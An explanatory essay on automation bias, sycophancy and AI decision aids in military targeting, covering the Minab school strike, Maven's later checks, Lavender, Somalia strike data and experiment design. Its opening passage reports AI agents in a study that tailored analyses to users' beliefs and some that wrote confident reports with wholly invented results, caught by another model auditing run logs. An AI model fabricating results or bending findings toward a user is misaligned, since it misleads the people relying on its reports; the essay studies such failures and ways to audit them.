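Researchers can detect sycophancy by changing only what the user appears to believe. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which AI agents analysed the same data to answer the same question. Some agents received neutral instructions, some read that the hypothesis was plausible, and some read that it was implausible. Two other groups were asked for supporting results, one within normal research practice and the other with explicit encouragement to keep trying analyses until something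 worked. An intelligence agency could run a similar test by giving a model the ship's file twice, once from an analyst who suspects nuclear components and once from one who suspects a dairy. If the completed matrices differ, the model is responding to the analyst as well as to the evidence.

In pilot runs, some of the AI agents produced confident reports in which all the results were invented. The researchers therefore had another model read the full record of every run to check that the reported figures matched the agent's actual calculations. Intelligence reports could similarly be kept with the chatbot's record, so that a reviewer could check whether the manifest supported the stated cargo. A polished final report alone gives a reviewer much less to check. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so whether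 anyone makes such a check may depend on which unit wrote the report.

The auditor or critic can have biases too. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) is about confirmation bias in language models, which would lead a model to favour its own hypothesis rather than the user's. Asking the chatbot that identified the cargo to criticise its own answer is therefore a weak check. A different model that sees the evidence but neither the chatbot's answer nor the analyst's suspicion cannot be swayed by either. But it also cannot look for flaws in an argument it has not seen, so an agency might use it first and a devil's advocate afterwards.

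### Advisers to senior commanders

Sycophancy could do the most harm at the top of the chain of command, where fewer people are willing to contradict the person deciding. Senior officers also make key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition, according to a 2022 study in which Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers.

Proponents of AI advisers want to strengthen that intuition without replacing it. They suggest that a system could rank courses of action using data on terrain, weather and forces, or draw diagrams that help a commander picture how a manoeuvre would unfold. It could also offer alternative simulations to challenge the commander's assumptions. Wearable sensors could warn commanders who were too tired to think clearly, though this would require intimate personal data and the commanders' consent. These are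 possible benefits, and their proponents acknowledge that the same systems could cause automation bias.

The proposal to rank and narrow the options conflicts with the proposal to challenge a commander's assumptions, which requires keeping alternatives available. Narrowing saves time, and a 2023 US Army handbook allows a commander with very little time to have staff develop only one course of action. But a system that discards all but one plan before the commander sees them removes the competing hypotheses that ACH was meant to preserve. It could at least show the best rejected plan and the assumption that would have to change for that plan to rank first.

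To limit automation bias, the commander should form a view before seeing the system's recommendation. To limit sycophancy, the system should finish its assessment before learning what the commander thinks. A designer can meet both conditions by having each record an assessment separately and then showing where they differ. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people who had answered first still abandoned correct judgements when the AI disagreed. Because a disagreement does not show who is right, the comparison should include the evidence behind each assessment as well as the conclusion.

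## Machine checks added to Maven after the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A US military database still listed the building as a naval facility. Over the following months, the military changed the Maven Smart System, the software its staff use to plan strikes, to check intelligence about targets for errors. These checks serve partly as a devil's advocate, but in a real war. Whether they reduce bias depends on what went wrong in Minab and on how much checking people still do themselves.

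### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to bring AI to the armed forces. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the current platform, which puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (Centcom), which directs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

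Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and people check the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. This is automation by consent, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, because the strike requires the user's order.

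At the time of the strike, Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Claude does not recommend targets directly, but connects Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use.

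Many targets come from a database built before a campaign rather than from a yellow box. Defense One describes the planning process. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to the targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the list into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Maven shortens some of these stages. If the database lists a school as a naval facility, the people at later stages will probably treat it as one and plan the strike competently.

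CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That comparison does not include how many targets either team got wrong. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that collects the data could leave more time for judgement, but commanders can also use the time saved to strike more targets. In Iran, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying the total reached 13,000 in 38 days.

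### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base on the same site. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. In an image from December 2025, people seem to be playing in the yard. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, reports that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

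An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that military agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence behind each entry current. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

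According to Xinhua, both databases carried a warning that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing subordinates for targets, so staff first updated the entries for aircraft, missile launchers and other things that could soon threaten American forces. Senior commanders disregarded the warning about the rest out of what CNN's sources called "expediency". When the war began, some lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, were still based on intelligence about ten years old.

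People had other chances to catch the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that reviewers normally look over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have computer-vision software compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is also unclear whether Centcom carried it out.

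The Pentagon had dismissed most of its civilian-protection staff. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Centcom's own team went from ten to one. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Even a team of ten might not have reviewed a low-priority target, but one person had almost no chance of doing so.

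The strike came at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Death counts vary. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and Xinhua nearly 200. Erfan gives at least 123 children killed, and the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı gives 168, more than O'Connor's total for all civilians.

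### How much did AI contribute?

Erfan's article lists over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and staffing cuts, although its headline has the Pentagon blaming AI. O'Connor gives a similar list and adds the ignored warnings. The most specific evidence of over-reliance is that some Centcom personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not.

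If those personnel checked less because of that expectation, they made an omission error, though an unusual one, because Maven may never have been meant to do the checks they expected. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Telling operators how accurate Maven is would not correct this kind of mistake, but a screen listing which checks the software had and had not run on a target might. The need for such a screen is growing because new users are the least likely to know what the system leaves out, and the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper.

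Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts, who they say missed changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information, and that even an internet search could have prevented the strike. He also points out that the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound had probably been on a list for years.

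His article appeared in March, before the reports about the analyst's note and the ignored warnings. Those reports support him in part, since people let the entry go out of date and people decided to use it anyway. But they also show that one analyst did see the school, and that the information got lost between two computer systems.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the middle position that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but carried it into decisions much faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This account fits the known facts best. A slower campaign could also have hit the school if nobody had rechecked the entry. Lawfare cites two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021, so such errors do not require a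 pace of 1,000 targets a day. But a slower pace would have given staff more time to get to the lower-priority entries.

The commanders overrode a correct machine warning from the databases, which does not look like automation bias. By the looser standard that many experiments use, it counts as algorithm aversion, although their reported motive was haste, not distrust. People in the same chain of command also relied on a check that Maven did not perform.

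All of this comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting, says that Centcom received the findings of an independent investigation in April. As of early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. The military has not formally accepted responsibility, although Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

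### The new checks

Bloomberg reported in September that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the software since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* summarises the main ones. Erfan quotes Palantir as saying that Maven can now "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The last row of the table is a change in procedure. The errors in the second and third columns are inferences from the earlier experiments and from what happened in Minab, not measured results.

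| Change | Human error it could catch | New error it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Maven reassesses the intelligence behind a target | Approving a target because earlier reviewers did | Skipping a fresh look because the machine has "reviewed" the target, perhaps using the same old images |
| Maven flags anomalies and inconsistencies | Overlooking a conflict between two sources | Treating the absence of a flag as clearance |
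| Maven helps judge whether a building is military or civilian | Keeping the original label after the building's use has changed | Accepting a wrong "military" label that now seems to have independent support |
| Analysts get more open-source intelligence | Missing a website, map listing or social-media account | Assuming that a place with no online presence has no civilians, or believing false posts |
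| Staff refresh planned targets more strictly before approval | Using an old entry without knowing its age | Renewing the date on an entry without examining it |

The Minab school would have been an easy case for most of these checks. It had a website, a fence and its own entrance, and by 2018 it had painted walls and a football pitch that were visible from space. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could flag this kind of discrepancy for a person to examine. A village clinic with no website, in a former barracks, would be much harder to detect. If analysts get used to Maven finding the easy cases, they may be less alert to the hard ones.

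How much this matters depends on how good the software is and how much human checking declines. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes ten buildings that civilians now use. Analysts working without the software find six of them. The software flags five of the ten, and staff investigate every flag and reach the right answer.

| What analysts do about targets without a flag | Civilian buildings still on the list |
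|---|---|
| No software, and analysts review everything | 4 |
| Review them as carefully as before | 2 |
| Review them quickly and find one in five of the civilian buildings | 4 |
| Do not review them | 5 |

The software halves the number of mistakes if analysts keep working as they did. If their success rate on the remaining targets falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the benefit disappears, and if they stop checking, the list is worse than it was without the software. The second row also assumes that analysts find the buildings the software missed as easily as any others. If the software and the analysts rely on the same seven-year-old photograph, they will tend to miss the same buildings and the gain will be smaller. The best argument for adding open sources is to avoid such shared errors.

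The software could also raise false alarms. If it flagged 5 per cent of the 990 genuine military targets, there would be about 50 false flags and five correct ones. Staff who learned that ten flags in 11 were wrong might start to dismiss them, particularly with a commander asking for more targets. The database warnings before the war may have been easy to dismiss for a similar reason, since a notice that applies to targets all over Iran does not identify which ones are schools. A specific warning, such as "A school's website gives this address", is harder to ignore and takes a minute to check.

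People still make the decision when Maven raises a specific flag. Pentagon officials say that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own, and senior commanders had already overridden one correct warning. The reported changes do not include a rule that flags must be resolved before a strike. Without one, a flag can help an analyst catch something they overlooked, but a commander who has decided to accept the risk can still proceed.

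### The database stays wrong

Maven also cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative intelligence databases. If it flags a former barracks as a school and the planners drop the target, the database will still list the building as a barracks until somebody changes the entry. Planners who use that entry in a later campaign, perhaps without Maven, will start from the same mistake. In 2019, one tool likewise contained the correct information about Minab while the error remained in another.

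Letting the software rewrite the database would be risky, because a wrong correction would reach every user with the authority of an official record. An enemy could also try to protect a weapons store by inventing a school at the same address online. A safer design would turn each confirmed flag into a correction request and make a named person at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, responsible for answering it. Until that person answered, every user who opened the entry could see that someone had disputed it. The officers who acted on the false report about the Chinese ship were also shown no sign that it was in doubt.

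Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that merely copies existing tasks can make this kind of error faster. He thinks militaries rarely get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them, and in that respect the changes to Maven are an improvement. But he says the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Zhang reports that in 2025 the Pentagon stopped developing a database that would have helped it track incidents in which its forces harmed civilians. Without it, Centcom will find it hard to learn which targets the new checks missed.

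### Time to review, and the dispute over Lavender

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence. One reviewer working through 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each, while twenty reviewers dividing the same targets would have almost half an hour for each. These figures show why staffing cuts matter as much as the speed of the software, but they don't estimate how much time Centcom's staff had, because much of the work on planned targets happens before a war starts.

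Reports about Lavender, the Israeli system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, describe much shorter reviews. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

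The two positions are partly compatible, because a rule can require an independent examination that officers under pressure do not carry out. If the officers' account is right, their check could catch only one kind of error, and a man whom the system had wrongly listed as a militant would always pass it. More time would not have helped much unless the officers also had other evidence, such as the reasons for the listing.

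Lavender classified people as militants, so an officer who accepted a classification without checking it may have made an ordinary commission error. In Minab, the wrong label came from an old human judgement in a database, and the system passed it on quickly without flagging it. Maven's new checks are meant to address this second problem. If they begin to classify buildings as military themselves, they could also lead officers to make commission errors.

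### Maven's early use in Somalia

A Palantir spokesperson has called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The longest record used to check that claim comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars that The Intercept also published, concludes that there is no evidence that the technology reduced harm.

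Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Shabibi uses its data to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The deaths-per-strike row can be calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
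| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The last row implies around nine harmful strikes out of 64 before and just over 30 out of 153 after, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The data therefore give fairly weak evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous, and much stronger evidence that the number of strikes rose.

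If Maven worked as intended, strikes would be expected to increase, because its purpose is to find targets faster. But the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Forces striking there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these factors.

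The timing suggests that the rule change was the main cause. Inquirer News' *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports Amnesty International's finding that strikes surged from April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. American forces carried out 34 in the rest of that year, more than in the previous five years combined. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes on Al-Shabab increase under Trump* cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, which shows a much smaller rise from 38 in 2017 to at least 46 in 2018. The general in charge of US Africa Command said the new policy let his forces attack targets "in a more rapid fashion". Shabibi's "before" period includes those eight months, so the comparison does not separate the old rules from the new ones or isolate Maven's effect.

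The military also rejects the casualty counts. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes over more than a decade, although its own internal documents listed allegations of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. The official figures include too few deaths to compare. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that Maven assisted with those it did not. For the same reason, nobody can use these data to show that Maven protected civilians.

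The early software may also be a poor guide to the present system. Bot Mutiny, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

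Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which Maven's role is known. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor named Barakat, the vehicle was carrying him and two friends home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven caught what the observers missed, but detecting a vehicle does not reveal who is inside, and somebody still had to judge whether the occupants were fighters. The reported 2026 check on civilian use concerns buildings, so it would not have helped with that judgement.

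## How to test whether a design reduces bias

Maven and looser rules for strikes came to Somalia at about the same time, so the casualty data cannot separate their effects. Experimenters can separate such causes because they choose who gets which software and know the right answers in advance. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the research on automation bias and found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

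### Three groups of operators

Suppose a navy wants to know whether a redesigned display helps radar operators tell hostile contacts from friendly ones. The standard display shows the machine's label for each contact, and the redesigned one also shows the evidence against that label. The navy recruits operators who will use the system in service and randomly assigns each to a display with no machine aid, the standard display or the redesigned one. They all work through the same recorded contacts in a simulator.

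Random assignment makes it likely that the groups start with similar skills, which was not true of the West Point cadets and the public. Comparing the two aided groups then shows the effect of the redesign, and the unaided group shows which mistakes people make without an aid.

The testers have the machine mark some friendly contacts as hostile, to test for commission errors, and give no alert for some real attackers, to test for omission errors.

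*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this kind in medicine. In it, 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of drugs to be prescribed included one that would harm the patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients and correctly warned about the harmful drug for another three. For the other three, it missed the harmful drug and gave a false warning about a safe one.

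| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the harmful drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed nearly half of the harmful drugs with no software, as the first column shows, so the faulty alerts added about 29 percentage points to the misses in the last column. Without the first column, the software would seem to blame for all of those misses. The faulty alerts were responsible for much more of the second error, adding 57 points.

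In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, each student worked under all three conditions. This design needs fewer people, but practice can distort the result. In the mine-hunting experiment by Knocton and colleagues, people averaged 70 per cent in their first block without the aid, 84 per cent in a later block without it, and 81 or 82 per cent with it. The aid appears to help by at least 11 percentage points compared with the first block, but to do slight harm compared with the later one. Lyell and colleagues dealt with this problem by randomising whether students worked without alerts first or last. Using a separate group for each condition avoids the problem if everyone gets the same amount of practice.

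In both aided groups, operators classify the contact, see the machine's label and then answer again. Asking for a first answer adds friction, which could change how people use the standard aid and hide part of the difference between the designs. To check for this, the testers could ask for a first answer on only a random half of the contacts and compare the final answers on the two halves.

An operator who sticks to a wrong answer after seeing correct advice from an AI may distrust machines or may just be confident in that answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that its measure of algorithm aversion does not distinguish between the two. Testers could attribute some of the same recommendations to a human analyst. If operators rejected these as often as the ones attributed to the AI, distrust of machines would be an unlikely explanation.

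### Why both errors count

The useful cases for measuring reliance are those in which the advice contradicts the operator's first answer. Suppose the advice is right in 90 per cent of them, and the two aided groups respond as follows:

| When advice contradicts the operator | Standard aid | Redesigned aid |
|---|---|---|
| Follows wrong advice | 30% | 10% |
| Rejects right advice | 5% | 10% |
| **Total error** | **0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%** | **0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 10% = 10%** |

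The redesign cuts commission errors by two thirds but makes operators less accurate overall, because they make more errors when the advice is right, and right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice. A manufacturer could present the redesign as a success by publishing only the top row.

The navy might want the redesign anyway. In every 100 disagreements, it prevents two commission errors and adds 4.5 rejections of good advice, so it is worthwhile if a commission error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. The harm from each error depends on the advice. Accepting a wrong "hostile" label can lead the crew to shoot down an airliner, while rejecting a correct one can lose the ship. The testers should therefore report results for hostile and friendly contacts separately, which the Navy's eight-team experiment did not do.

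The 90 per cent in this example is the machine's accuracy when it contradicts the operator, which is usually lower than its overall accuracy. If a machine instead classifies 90 per cent of all contacts correctly and operators classify 80 per cent correctly, with two possible answers and independent mistakes, the machine is right and the operator wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of contacts, and the reverse is true on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. They therefore disagree on 26 per cent of contacts, and the machine is wrong in 8 / 26, or 31 per cent, of those disagreements.

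With that proportion, the response rates in the table lead to the opposite conclusion, because total error in disagreements falls from 12.7 per cent with the standard aid to 10 per cent with the redesigned one. The redesign improves accuracy whenever the machine is wrong in more than a fifth of disagreements. A navy that used the manufacturer's overall accuracy figure could therefore reject a display that would help its crews.

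### How many operators a test needs

A test with too small a sample may show no significant difference even if the redesign works. Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size (the test's power), while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false positive if there is no effect.

The gap between the public and the cadets, who followed wrong advice 18.2 and 8.3 per cent of the time, is a plausible target for a good redesign. If p₁ and p₂ are those two rates, the number of wrong recommendations each group must receive is approximately

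n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Entering the rates gives 7.85 × 0.225 / 0.0098, or about 180 per group.

That number is correct only if the answers are independent, as they would be if 180 people each received one wrong recommendation. If each person receives several, that person's answers will resemble one another, because some people are more trusting than others. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong recommendations per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With four wrong recommendations per person and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so each group needs 288 wrong recommendations, spread over 72 people.

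| Wrong recommendations per person | Total per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 |
| 4 | 288 | 72 |
| 8 | 432 | 54 |
| 20 | 864 | 44 |

Showing each participant four wrong recommendations instead of one reduces the required sample by 108 people per group, but going from eight to 20 reduces it by only ten. More repetition would never bring the sample below 36 per group, because at this correlation even unlimited answers from one person provide only as much information as five independent answers.

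The harm that a redesign causes may be harder to detect than its benefit. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the rejection of correct advice requires about 430 independent answers per group. If each of the 72 people in a group disagrees with the machine 40 times, and the machine is right in 36 of those cases, the group gives 2,592 relevant answers. Because each person's answers are correlated, these carry only as much information as about 324 independent ones. The test would then have a 68 per cent chance of detecting the rise, and would need 96 people per group to reach 80 per cent. A test planned only around commission errors could therefore detect the benefit but miss the harm.

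Lyell and colleagues calculated that 120 students would be enough to detect a difference of 25 percentage points. That sample size suited their question because faulty alerts had a large effect, but the difference between two versions of a display is likely to be smaller.

### Why planting more errors distorts the result

An AI system good enough to use on a warship should rarely be wrong, so it takes a long time to test how operators respond to its errors. If it errs on 1 per cent of contacts, each operator has to classify 400 contacts to encounter four errors, and each group of 72 operators has to classify 28,800 in total. At two minutes per contact, every operator would spend more than 13 hours in the simulator.

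Experimenters usually avoid this by making the machine wrong far more often. It was wrong about half the time in the cadet experiment and for half the patients who had alerts in the prescribing experiment. But Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems, so the error rate affects the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

A test in which the aid makes many errors probably underestimates how often operators will follow a rare wrong label in service. It may also misjudge the redesign. If frequent errors put all the operators on guard, they will do well with the standard aid, and the redesign will seem unnecessary. But a display that encourages doubt will raise average accuracy more when there are many errors to catch, so the test could make the redesign look better than it would be at sea.

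Frequent errors do not eliminate the bias, as the prescribing students showed. Lyell and colleagues told them the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to check each one against a drug reference. Students who didn't check had little chance to discover how unreliable the alerts were.

Testers can limit the distortion by letting participants build up trust before planting any errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Some of the radiologists may have become suspicious partway through those 40. Only the first planted error is certain to reach people who have never seen the machine fail, so the cleanest analysis would use only that error and would need 180 people per group.

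The testers could also vary the error rate. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared an aid that was 90 per cent reliable with one that was 65 per cent reliable. Three quarters of the trials were identical for both groups, so any difference in how the groups responded to the same advice on those trials must have come from the rest of their experience. The instructions could have caused it as well as the errors, because the researchers told one group that the aid was "highly reliable" and the other that it was "reasonably reliable". The navy could give everyone the same instructions, make the machine wrong 10 per cent of the time for some operators and 2 per cent for others, and see whether the redesign's advantage shrinks as errors become rarer.

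The planted errors should also resemble real ones. *Transparent systems, opaque results* made the aid in its ship-manoeuvring experiment wrong more often on difficult trials, as a real aid probably would be. But people also make more mistakes of their own on difficult trials, which makes it harder to tell which mistakes the aid caused. The group without an aid solves this problem if it sees the same contacts, because its mistakes show how difficult each contact is.

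### Testing for biases operators already have

To find out whether a display corrects a bias that operators already have, testers must first make the bias appear, which can be difficult. They cannot find this out by planting machine errors.

In 2025, Livingston, Decker and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory tried to elicit three biases with written questions (*Elicitation of Cognitive Biases in Military Decision-Making Contexts*). One was the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more appealing. Participants chose between a slow, secure computer network and a fast, riskier one. The researchers included a third network, slower and riskier than the fast one, to make the fast one look good. They also tested the compromise effect, which is a preference for the middle option, and zero-risk bias, which is a preference for eliminating one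 risk entirely even when another choice would reduce total risk more.

The zero-risk question has the clearest wrong answer. A sandstorm is about to hit two bases, and there are only enough protective covers for one base's tanks. Two of the three plans would each leave 10 tanks disabled in total. The third would leave none disabled at one base but 12 at the other. Unless some tanks matter more than others, anyone who picks the third plan accepts two extra losses to bring one base's losses to zero.

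Livingston and colleagues report "some success" in eliciting the biases, though biased choices were not in the majority. The rate for the attraction effect seems higher. Participants were counted as showing it between 61 and 74 per cent of the time, depending on their attitude to graphs. Without a baseline, this rate is hard to interpret. If two of the three answers counted as wrong, someone choosing at random would be wrong 67 per cent of the time. A clearer test would offer some participants only the first two networks and see whether adding the third changes how many people choose the fast network.

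The experiment also tested a simple design change by showing participants graphs with some of the questions. The graphs did not reduce any of the three biases. This is weak evidence about military displays, because Livingston and colleagues do not describe the participants' occupations and some of the questions were civilian, including one about choosing buses for a transport company. The researchers discarded answers from people who had apparently read faster than 1,000 words a minute. A military test needs a similar check, because an operator who clicks through without reading can look the same as one who trusts the machine.

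To test for confirmation bias, the navy could give some operators a false first impression. Half the operators in each aided group hear a briefing that warns of an attack from the north, and the rest hear a neutral one. All then see the same harmless aircraft arriving from the north. The invented results below show how often they call it hostile.

| | Warning | Neutral briefing | Effect of the warning |
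|---|---|---|---|
| Standard aid | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Redesigned aid | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

The redesign cuts the effect of the warning by more than half, but average error falls only from 27.5 to 25 per cent, because operators who heard the neutral briefing made more errors with the redesign. A test that measured only accuracy would show little of the reduction in bias. Detecting that reduction would take about 257 independent answers in each of the table's four combinations, compared with 180 per group for commission errors.

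If the briefing's warning were real evidence, operators would be right to give it some weight. Each aircraft should therefore have something that settles its identity regardless of the briefing, such as a matching entry in the flight list. An operator who still calls the aircraft hostile has either not checked that evidence or not believed it. The Naval Research Laboratory team has also built a tank game to induce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first figure or judgement. A game that lasts several rounds may model a ship's watch better than a single written question does.

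### Stress, late feedback and months of use

Any display can look good in a quiet simulator. Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, and that it seems to increase with the mental load of a decision. The test should therefore add time pressure and competing work, such as radio calls that need an answer.

The testers must also check that the added load makes the task harder. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students while they were prescribing and gave some patients longer lists of drugs and symptoms, but found no effect on automation bias. Without alerts, students missed 48.3 per cent of the harmful drugs on the long lists and 45.8 per cent on the short ones, so the longer lists had barely made the task harder. The researchers acknowledge that this limited what they could conclude about complexity. In the navy's test, if errors in the group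 without an aid did not rise under pressure, that would show that the pressure had not made the task harder.

In most experiments, participants either learn at once whether they were right or never learn. Officers often find out much later, after many decisions have contributed to the outcome. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied delayed feedback with 26 people playing a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end.

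The score depended mostly on when players launched their defending aircraft. After a bad result, many of them kept the same approach to defence and instead delayed their attacks, which affected the score less. Parakh and Feigh infer that players could not tell which decisions had caused the failure and blamed the wrong adviser's part of the plan. The evidence is only suggestive, because difficulty changed from game to game and some players may have been adapting to a stronger or weaker enemy. But the same problem could plausibly arise in any system with several AI components. For example, a commander who loses an aircraft because of a misidentification may start to distrust the software that plans routes.

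The navy could withhold results until the end of a simulated watch, then test the operators again the next day. It could also ask them which recommendation caused each bad outcome and compare their answers with the record.

Operators' behaviour may change even more with time than with stress, and a survey as short as the cadets' cannot show how. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments that examined both the degree of automation and people's experience with the system. Lyell and colleagues note that some people in this research followed wrong advice after viewing the evidence against it, so a record of which information operators opened cannot prove that they took it in.

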